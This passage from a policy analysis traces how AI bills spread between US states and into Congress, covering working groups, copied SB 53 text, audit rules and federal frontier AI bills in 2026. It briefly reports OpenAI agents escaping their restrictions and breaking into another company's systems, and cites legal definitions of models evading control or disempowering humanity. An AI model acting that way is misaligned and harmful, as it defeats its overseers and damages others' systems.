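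The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the network that Hertel-Fernandez studied, offers a model Right to Compute Act. ALEC may have copied Montana's successful bill and distributed it, or Montana may have been the first state to use ALEC's model. The date of Montana's law alone doesn't show which came first, because ALEC's legislators and companies discuss drafts before the council adopts them, and a state bill can draw on a draft or supply its wording. Either way, a local think tank and a willing senator backed Montana's bill.

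A right to compute fits into a short bill more easily than a permit system does. It doesn't need a new agency, technical staff or a definition of a dangerous model, and it leaves courts to decide later which regulations go too far. A legislator can support it as a matter of principle without defending a computing threshold in committee.

### What makes a model bill travel

The bills that became law differ from CAIP's most obviously in scope. Of the bills affecting private AI companies that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked in 2025, about 9 percent became law, and most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment. Legislators were moving from broad frameworks to narrower disclosure rules, while CAIP was asking for a new agency, permits, new liability rules and emergency powers at once. SB 813 passed only after it had lost its legal protection for companies, its commission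 and nearly every obligation except those on the state agency and the verifiers.

Narrow bills can fail too. The bill from Romney and his colleagues covered only one type of risk and did not pass. Broad proposals can also find authors. The Great American AI Act, for example, has 45 sections and an author from each party.

Timing helps to explain that exception. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Bullock reports that this persuaded Trahan to support the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte had spent months trying to get a Democrat to join. Green-Lowe had been waiting for this kind of shock, but CAIP had laid off most of its staff the year before. Although its bill was still available to download, Congress no longer had a team that knew why each clause was there and could spend weeks helping an office to change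 it.

SB 813 survived its early problems because a legislator, McNerney, was willing to author it. He kept it going from one year to the next, accepted amendments from its critics and worked with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose own bill on AI auditors was moving through the legislature at the same time. A model bill without a legislator has no one to make those compromises. CAIP offered to let offices take whatever they wanted, but an office still had to want something enough to use its time and political influence on it.

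ALEC finds authors for its bills by recruiting legislators before it has a bill to offer them. Hertel-Fernandez's figures from 1995 suggest this can work well. CAIP's 406 meetings gave it contacts in many offices, but not a comparable group of members who had already agreed with its aims. Fathom had no such network either, but it needed only one senator to get started.

Having a legislator willing to introduce the bill seems to have mattered most in these cases, although the bill's scope and timing affect who is willing. Before settling the text, an organisation can improve its chances by asking a few sympathetic offices what they would introduce. CAIP's drafters wrote what they considered "the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity, which was more than any office in Congress was prepared to introduce.

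## How do AI bills spread from one state to another?

AI bills have spread between states in two ways. In some cases, outside organisations arranged meetings where legislators from several states settled on an approach before any of them had passed a law. In others, one state copied a law that another had already enacted, and outside organisations campaigned for similar text in one state after another.

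### A network of lawmakers

The Future of Privacy Forum, a research body funded largely by companies, convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which brought together state legislators who had been working on AI since 2022. The group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states when the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced a public web page for it that October. Ten legislators, three of them Republicans, and an official from California's privacy agency formed a steering committee. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired the committee.

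The Future of Privacy Forum did the organising that busy legislators in different states would have struggled to do themselves. According to its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the Forum handled administration and helped the steering committee find speakers. Open sessions, where outside experts spoke, alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not report who had said what, even to other Forum employees. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the Forum subsidised legislators with contacts and expertise instead of finished bill text.

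The Forum called itself a "neutral facilitator". It said that lawmakers set the agenda and that any model bill would come from members of the group acting on their own. It typically did not endorse legislation. Its *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* lists more than 220 member companies, but their representatives could address the group only if the steering committee invited them as experts.

In December 2024 the group published an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, signed by 62 legislators from 32 states. They agreed that consumers should know when AI makes an important decision about them and that people should oversee such decisions. They also planned to release draft model bills within weeks. The signatories had quite different aims. They included Daniel Zolnikov, whose right-to-compute law Montana enacted four months later, and Alex Bores,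 who was about to introduce an AI safety bill in New York.

### Shared definitions

The best-known bills by members of the group came from Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas. They covered AI used in "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Companies that built or used these systems would have to assess them for discrimination.

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), by three of the Forum's staff, traces some of the common wording. In 2024, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, Colorado's AI Act and a Virginia bill all regulated a "high-risk artificial intelligence system". Connecticut's bill introduced the test that AI must be a "substantial factor" in a decision before the rules apply, and Colorado adopted it. Under Colorado's definition, the system's output had to help in making the decision and be capable of changing the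 result. Software that ranks job applicants would probably meet that test, while a tool that only schedules their interviews would not.

A California bill from the same year, AB 2930, used a different main term, "automated decision tool", but like Colorado's bill it applied to consequential decisions. Colorado's bill defined these as decisions with a "material, legal, or similarly significant effect" on someone's access to a service, and California's used the same adjectives in a different order. Rice and colleagues trace this language to the European Union's data protection regulation, so two state bills can look alike because both borrowed from an older law.

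Connecticut and Colorado are a stronger case for the network's influence, because the term was new and Maroney and Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the two bills, both sat on the steering committee. Because the sessions were closed, it is impossible to tell whether they shared the wording there or in some other conversation.

"Substantial factor" was meant as a compromise, but Rice and colleagues found that neither side supported it. Companies thought it was unclear, and civil rights groups thought it gave too little protection. A New York City law on hiring software had already given some reason for concern. It applied to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. Employers may have ignored the law or decided that their tools fell outside it.

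### The dispute over the Forum

By early 2025 both free-market and consumer groups objected to the bills, according to a news report reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Free-market groups, including R Street itself and the Mercatus Center, thought the paperwork would slow innovation and keep new companies out. Consumer groups objected that a company could avoid the requirements through "sufficient human review", which might mean one employee approving whatever the software recommended. They also disliked limits on people's right to sue. Workday, a human resources company facing a discrimination lawsuit connected with its hiring software, endorsed the lawmakers' efforts.

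On 24 January Adam Thierer of R Street challenged Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, on social media about the Forum's role in promoting the bills. Polonetsky published a fuller answer on 25 February. He wrote that the Forum did not want to import European-style regulation, that over 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector, and that its government grants did not pay for the working group. He denied any role in the Texas bill, whose author, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He then announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group, to protect the Forum's reputation as non-partisan.

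Senator Ted Cruz (2025), the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky six weeks after the withdrawal, alleging that the Forum was trying to hide its work for the Biden administration. The Forum had received two federal grants in February 2024 and announced them under a headline about advancing President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump revoked the order, the Forum changed the headline to one about privacy technology. Cruz also listed the Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills as "developed with FPF's assistance", and complained that the Forum would not name any members of the group outside the steering committee.

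An archived copy of the page confirms that the headline was changed. The change does not show that federal money paid for work on state bills, and Cruz asked the Forum whether it had. Polonetsky's denial about the bills covered only Texas. The Forum had submitted comments on Connecticut's bill, and Rice and colleagues wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". The Forum therefore did more than book speakers, but this is well short of evidence that it drafted any of the four bills. A convenor can also influence legislation without writing it, by helping to choose whom legislators hear from. Publishing the membership and the list of speakers would have let outsiders judge how balanced the sessions were without revealing what anyone said.

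### What happened to the network and its bills

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy now offers a similar, invitation-only forum for state legislators and their staff. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced that it would first meet on 26 September 2025. The forum has a steering committee of legislators, the same confidentiality rule and a promise of neutrality, and adds an advisory council of academics. Kshirsagar does not present it as the working group's successor, so Princeton seems to have taken on the role without a formal handover.

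The bills fared badly. In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the state's version, and Capriglione replaced his Texas bill with a much narrower one. Colorado enacted its law in 2024, but companies never had to comply with it. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The legislature then replaced the law, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new one on 14 May, about six weeks before the old one was due to take effect.

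The replacement drops the requirements that companies take reasonable care against discrimination and assess their systems every year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still keep records and tell people about their use of AI. The replacement also drops the shared vocabulary, and now covers "automated decision making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

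### How California's text reached New York

Safety rules for frontier developers have spread more successfully, mostly by copying. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, borrowed parts of SB 1047 but left out its shutdown requirement and exempted universities, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*. He sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill in early 2025. His first version included yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections, but both were later removed.

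Encode, which had sponsored both of Wiener's bills in California, supported RAISE, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. So did the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. R Street organised a coalition letter against the bill, arguing that developers cannot foresee every misuse of their models. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and paid for advertisements, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

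New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. A governor there can ask for changes after a bill has passed and sign it once legislators agree to enact them the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the whole text with California's SB 53, almost word for word. According to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the bill would lose its ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its maximum fine of $30 million, and its coverage of developers based on their training spending rather than their revenue. Lapowsky's sources said that even Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had preferred some of RAISE's wording.

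City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators won back a few changes before Hochul signed the bill in December. She signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as saying she wanted the bill rewritten because the original lacked "adequate specificity".

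New York copied the definition of "catastrophic risk", among other clauses. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states' definitions are the same.

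Even the introductory findings came from California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits to New Yorkers. It also states that transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust", a phrase that professors wrote in the report by Newsom's panel. The phrase is now part of New York law, although New York did not commission the report.

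New York's clearest change was to the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. Developers must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, even if they have not confirmed it, whereas California allows 15 days. Legislators also replaced California's requirement that developers describe how they "approach" various risks with a requirement that they describe in detail how they "handle" them, which makes it harder to comply by stating general intentions.

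### Illinois adds audits

Illinois legislators had several bills based on SB 53 to choose from in 2026. One, *SB3312*, had the same title as the eventual law but went back to the Senate's assignments committee in May. The successful bill was SB 315, by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats. The Senate passed it 52–5, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

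The Secure AI Project, another of SB 53's sponsors, also worked on this bill. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) names the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, among the advocates who helped to shape it. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the group, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans requested some of the amendments. OpenAI also supported the bill, telling senators that aligned laws in three large states could create a "de facto national direction of travel".

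The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* draws on both the California and New York laws. The version the Senate passed has the same definition of catastrophic risk as those laws and New York's 72-hour deadline, but uses California's weaker verb, "approaches". Its main addition is a yearly independent audit from 2028, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

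Opponents objected mainly to the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said they were too expensive for startups with few or no lawyers and broke an understanding that the three states would follow one framework. The cost argument is weak, because only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor. His stronger objection, reported in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), was that no American company had accreditation to audit frontier models. Amendments then specified the experience an auditor must have. Wisor acknowledged that, because the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, a company could pass with a framework that leaves a dangerous model on the market.

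*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes two bills that had not become law by June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 is close to California's SB 53. Michigan's HB 4668 is better described as related to SB 53 than as copied from it, because the Republican Sarah Lightner introduced it before California had settled its final text, and it has different thresholds.

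| Bill | Developers with the main duties | Deadline for reporting most incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Revenue above $500 million | 15 days | Not required |
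| Michigan HB 4668 | Over $100 million spent on computing in a year, including over $5 million on one model | Developer decides whether and how to report | Required |

It is less clear which outside organisations worked on the Massachusetts and Michigan bills. CSIS found that many of the same civil society groups had contributed to state bills and the European Union's code of practice for AI, and that some shared philanthropic funders. The companies advising legislators were also largely the same everywhere.

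### The case for uniform rules

A developer releases the same model in every state, so a common definition of catastrophic risk lets it prepare one safety framework and one set of tests. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, which gives developers good reason to follow the shared rules nationwide.

Copying another state's AI bill benefits the public less than copying a privacy law does. A state privacy law gives rights to that state's residents, who might otherwise have none. But California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and people in New York can read them online. Lapowsky therefore considered a verbatim copy largely redundant, except that it would let New York's attorney general punish violations. That could still matter if California does not act, and New York's rules would remain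 if California repealed its own.

States can also build on what they copy. Illinois adopted New York's shorter deadline and added audits. It will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal one requires comparable audits. Bores said that New York's changes had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling". His claim is more persuasive for the deadline than for the law as a whole, since New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models to get a text close to California's.

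### What the copies repeated

The definition of a "critical safety incident" shows how a weakness can spread. California's late amendments limited which incidents developers must report, and New York and Illinois copied those limits. As a result, developers in all three states must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. New York's legislators had first passed a broader rule, which applied once there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm. The version they later negotiated covers far fewer events but has a much faster reporting deadline.

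The $500 million revenue threshold spread in the same way, even though Newsom's panel had warned about small companies. The original RAISE Act would have covered a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which, according to Transformer, was thought to be training large models without generating revenue. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A related Illinois bill, SB 3261, repeated this acknowledgement almost word for word.

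California's final text included concessions to industry, so it did not simply reflect the choices of one advocacy group or university panel. Other states that adopted the text inherited those concessions without having taken part in the negotiations, and the sponsors ended up promoting provisions they had accepted as compromises.

CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress, an argument that depends on states trying different things and waiting for results. Hochul proposed copying SB 53 before it had taken effect, when nobody could know whether its reporting rules worked. Colorado borrowed a definition from a Connecticut bill that had not passed. In Illinois, senators heard testimony on AI safety in April, but the Senate passed SB 315 about a week after its announcement in May. It was useful for legislators there to know that the text was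 politically acceptable elsewhere, but this did not show that it was effective.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the laws could lead to stronger ones or could lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards". Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 will be an early test. If California adopts the bill's broader definition of an incident, New York and Illinois will have to amend their laws or keep a definition that California wrote and then abandoned. New York's new AI office must publish recommended updates every year from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from 2029.

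## How do outside proposals reach the United States Congress?

California's committee analyses often name a bill's outside sponsor, but Congress keeps no such record. Members do not have to disclose who suggested a bill or wrote its first draft, so anyone who wants to know has to infer it from several kinds of evidence.

Endorsements are the easiest evidence of outside involvement to find, but also the weakest. For Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules, the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* lists 25 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and Carnegie Mellon University. Some may have suggested clauses, while others may only have agreed to be listed. Lobbying filings show which bills paid lobbyists worked on and how much their clients spent, but lobbyists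 don't have to report which side they took or what text they handed over.

Many bills open with "findings", in which the drafters justify the rest of the bill. These show whose statements the drafters used, but not necessarily who helped them. Press releases and news reports sometimes quote participants, who usually have a reason to claim or avoid credit.

Matching text is the best evidence of where wording came from. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research body, compared the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, with California's SB 53. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions came "almost verbatim" from the California law. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, but the match doesn't show that they took its wording to Congress, because an aide can copy a published statute without speaking to anyone.

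Dates can help rule out a source. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that urged Congress to adopt what the California, New York and Illinois safety laws have in common and then override the states. The draft Great American AI Act, which does much the same, came out two days later. Khan (2026) notes how close together the two documents appeared in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique of the blueprint. The bill's drafters had already been negotiating for months, so they can't have got the idea from the published blueprint, though OpenAI may have made the same case to them earlier in private.

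### A university's research cloud

The clearest example of a research body's proposal becoming federal law began at Stanford. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, called on the government to create a national research cloud. They argued that universities could no longer afford the computing power that large companies used for AI research, and that a shared public system would give academics access to both this computing power and government data. The leaders of more than 20 universities backed the call in a letter to the president and Congress.

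Within about three months, members of both parties had introduced a narrower bill to create a task force that would plan the system. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat whose district included Stanford, was one of its authors in the House. Congress added the task force to the annual defence authorisation act, which almost always passes, and the act became law in January 2021. The system was now called the National AI Research Resource, and Li served on the task force that designed it.

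The task force reported in January 2023 that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Eshoo and others then introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish it permanently. The House science committee approved the bill in 2024, but Congress did not pass it, and supporters reintroduced it in 2025. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot version of the resource since January 2024.

The draft Great American AI Act would also have put the resource into law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The formal bill that followed in July omitted the research provisions. Congress took less than a year to agree to study Stanford's idea, but more than five years later it had still not permanently established the resource in law.

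The difference in cost explains much of this. A task force needs little money and doesn't commit anyone to building anything, while a bill that follows its advice has to compete for billions of dollars with everything else Congress funds. The universities also had an interest in the outcome, since their researchers would be the main users of public computing. That doesn't make the case for it wrong, and Scott Wiener found it convincing enough to put a state version, CalCompute, into two California bills.

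### From a campaign to a moratorium bill

Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, called for a nationwide halt to data centre construction in October 2025. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, recalled that people mostly dismissed the idea without considering it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*). Within months other groups had joined the call and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was promoting it. On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill for a moratorium (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

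The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and also those that can draw more than 20 megawatts and are equipped for high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release.
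- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres could not raise household electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would need local consent and would have to create union jobs.

The last set fits the concerns of an environmental group, but the first goes well beyond them, because it would protect "the future of humanity" as well as privacy and health. Food & Water Watch seems to have supplied the idea of halting construction, which Sanders used as a way to slow AI development in general. The idea may also have had other sources, since by March dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering their own pauses.

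The published text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) has a stamp from the Senate's legislative counsel dated 6:11 pm the day before the announcement. The stamp shows who put the bill into legal form, but not who gave Sanders's staff their first outline.

The bill's findings never mention Food & Water Watch. The first list names nine business leaders and Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. It gives statements by seven of the business leaders, including Elon Musk, and describes the projects of the other two, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. A second list, of calls for regulation or a pause, includes the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. It also includes a later statement, signed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that called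 for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organised both.

Quoting executives is a sensible tactic, because the industry can't easily call its own leaders alarmist. But some of the executives quoted had endorsed less than the bill proposes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said they would favour a slowdown if other countries slowed down too. The bill would start the moratorium at home without waiting for other countries, and would put pressure on them by banning exports of AI hardware to those without comparable laws.

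Almost nobody expected the bill to pass, but it was still useful to campaigners who wanted something milder. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that Anthropic has given $20 million, warned the White House that betting on very light regulation was risky. If that bet failed, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

### Who helped with the superintelligence ban?

In September 2026 Sanders proposed a stronger measure with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and presented the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate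 death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition could cover models already on sale, although Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

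No public evidence shows that an outside organisation drafted this bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* doesn't credit or list any group. It quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous. The named supporters were individuals. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself.

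Among advocacy groups, ControlAI is an obvious candidate to have helped with Sanders and Casar's bill behind the scenes. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives in favour of one. This pressure may have made Sanders and Casar more willing to propose a ban, but it is not evidence that ControlAI helped to draft the bill. The bill and the model bill that the Center for AI Policy published in 2024 both propose a new agency, advance approval and long prison terms, but anyone who wanted to stop dangerous AI by law might arrive at those three things independently.

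Other safety groups were wary of the proposal. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said Casar and Sanders deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was necessary. Opponents criticised the idea without waiting for the text. On the day of the announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would delay medical advances and keep costs high for families.

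### Comments on a draft

Most research bodies have no mass campaign and no senator ready to introduce their idea, but they can comment on a bill that legislators have already drafted. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan invited such comments when they released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, saying that they wanted to improve the bill before introducing it. They introduced its core on 23 July as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Obernolte was the sponsor and Trahan one of five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Comparing the two versions shows which requests the legislators met in those seven weeks.

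The biggest argument was over preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed only a few affected laws. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, and California would lose a law on disclosing training data and part of one on watermarking AI-generated content.

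Bullock thought that courts would read the clause more widely, because they tend to look at what a law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely. Federal law already barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that California could not enforce the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state might pass a child safety law about how companies offer chatbots to the public. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development.

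Bullock proposed that Congress override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and replace each with a federal rule on the same subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president is Carson, opposed the preemption clause altogether. Carson told Roll Call that the clause would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. ARI had also paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

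Industry groups also had requests. NetChoice, a technology trade association, generally supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and feared for companies' trade secrets. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* took no side but pointed out where the draft differed from state laws. For example, the draft used California's 15-day deadline for reporting most safety incidents, not the shorter one in New York and Illinois. A developer with less than $50 million in revenue would have no duties, however powerful its model.

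| Criticism of the June draft, or difference from state law | Raised by | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides too many state laws | Bullock, ARI, Alliance for Secure AI | Overrides only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but permanently |
| It protects whistleblowers only if they report a breach of federal law | Bullock | No whistleblower section |
| Nothing clearly happens if a verifier finds a company's safeguards inadequate | Bullock | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model, but only if a catastrophe is imminent |
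| Audits are too demanding | NetChoice | Ongoing outside assessment only for about five very large developers; a yearly audit for other large ones |
| Incident reports are slower than in New York and Illinois | FPF | 72 hours |
| Developers with little revenue are exempt | FPF | Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish reports on it and report incidents |

The new preemption clause was close to the exchange Bullock had proposed, and it also protected state laws on matters such as child safety. But the legislators also removed the three-year limit. Bullock had worried that a weak 2026 compromise would last too long, and the July text made that more likely.

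Encouragement from a congressional office does not always lead to a change in the bill, as the whistleblower section shows. Bullock wanted the section to cover employees who report a serious danger even when their company has broken no law, as a separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would do. Trahan's office indicated that it might make this change, but the July bill dropped the protection already in the draft.

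ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credited the sponsors with addressing some of public interest groups' concerns. This is fairly good evidence that the sponsors listened, because ARI still opposed important parts of the bill and had little reason to flatter them. ARI's remaining objections were serious ones. It complained that the state rules would lapse at once, while the private bodies meant to check AI companies would take years to set up. Khan had warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint a month earlier. ARI also objected to letting developers themselves weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model.

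Comments were not the only influence on the July text. That month the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into another company's systems, which was a strong argument for faster reports and an emergency power, whether or not a think tank had asked for them. The changes to preemption are easier to connect to the comments, because critics had requested the protection for state laws on chatbots and the news about the agents gave no reason to add it.

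The bill did not get a vote even after its text improved. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Anthropic writes its own bill

Anthropic took a complete draft of a federal AI bill directly to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. This is an opinion piece, and most of the critics it quotes want strict regulation, but they object to specific provisions.

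Both texts would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the evaluators for the largest companies. Anthropic's draft had no licences or standards for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Bullock expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, a problem he had also identified in Illinois's law.

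The texts also differed on how to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after making a written finding, and the company could then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

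Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state safety laws and prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would have barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules if they proved too weak.

Hashim found that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on company security, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with AI systems that do AI research. There is also a respectable case for involving a court. In June, the government had used export controls, with no prior hearing, to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, so the company and its customers had reason to want a judge involved. But the draft went further than due process requires, since a court can review a suspension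 soon after it starts.

The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published position. Khan notes that in June Anthropic had proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under the draft, the government would have to go to court first. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in response to the criticism that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

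Anthropic got a more hostile reception than might be expected, given that it had supported SB 53 alongside Encode a year earlier. Calvin now said that its draft made him "viscerally angry". Much of the criticism was about the draft's substance, but the secrecy probably made the reaction worse. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft and asked for comments, whereas Anthropic's critics first saw its text in a leak, after lawmakers had seen it.

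### The bills of December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
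| Lead members | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, which models must meet |
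| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

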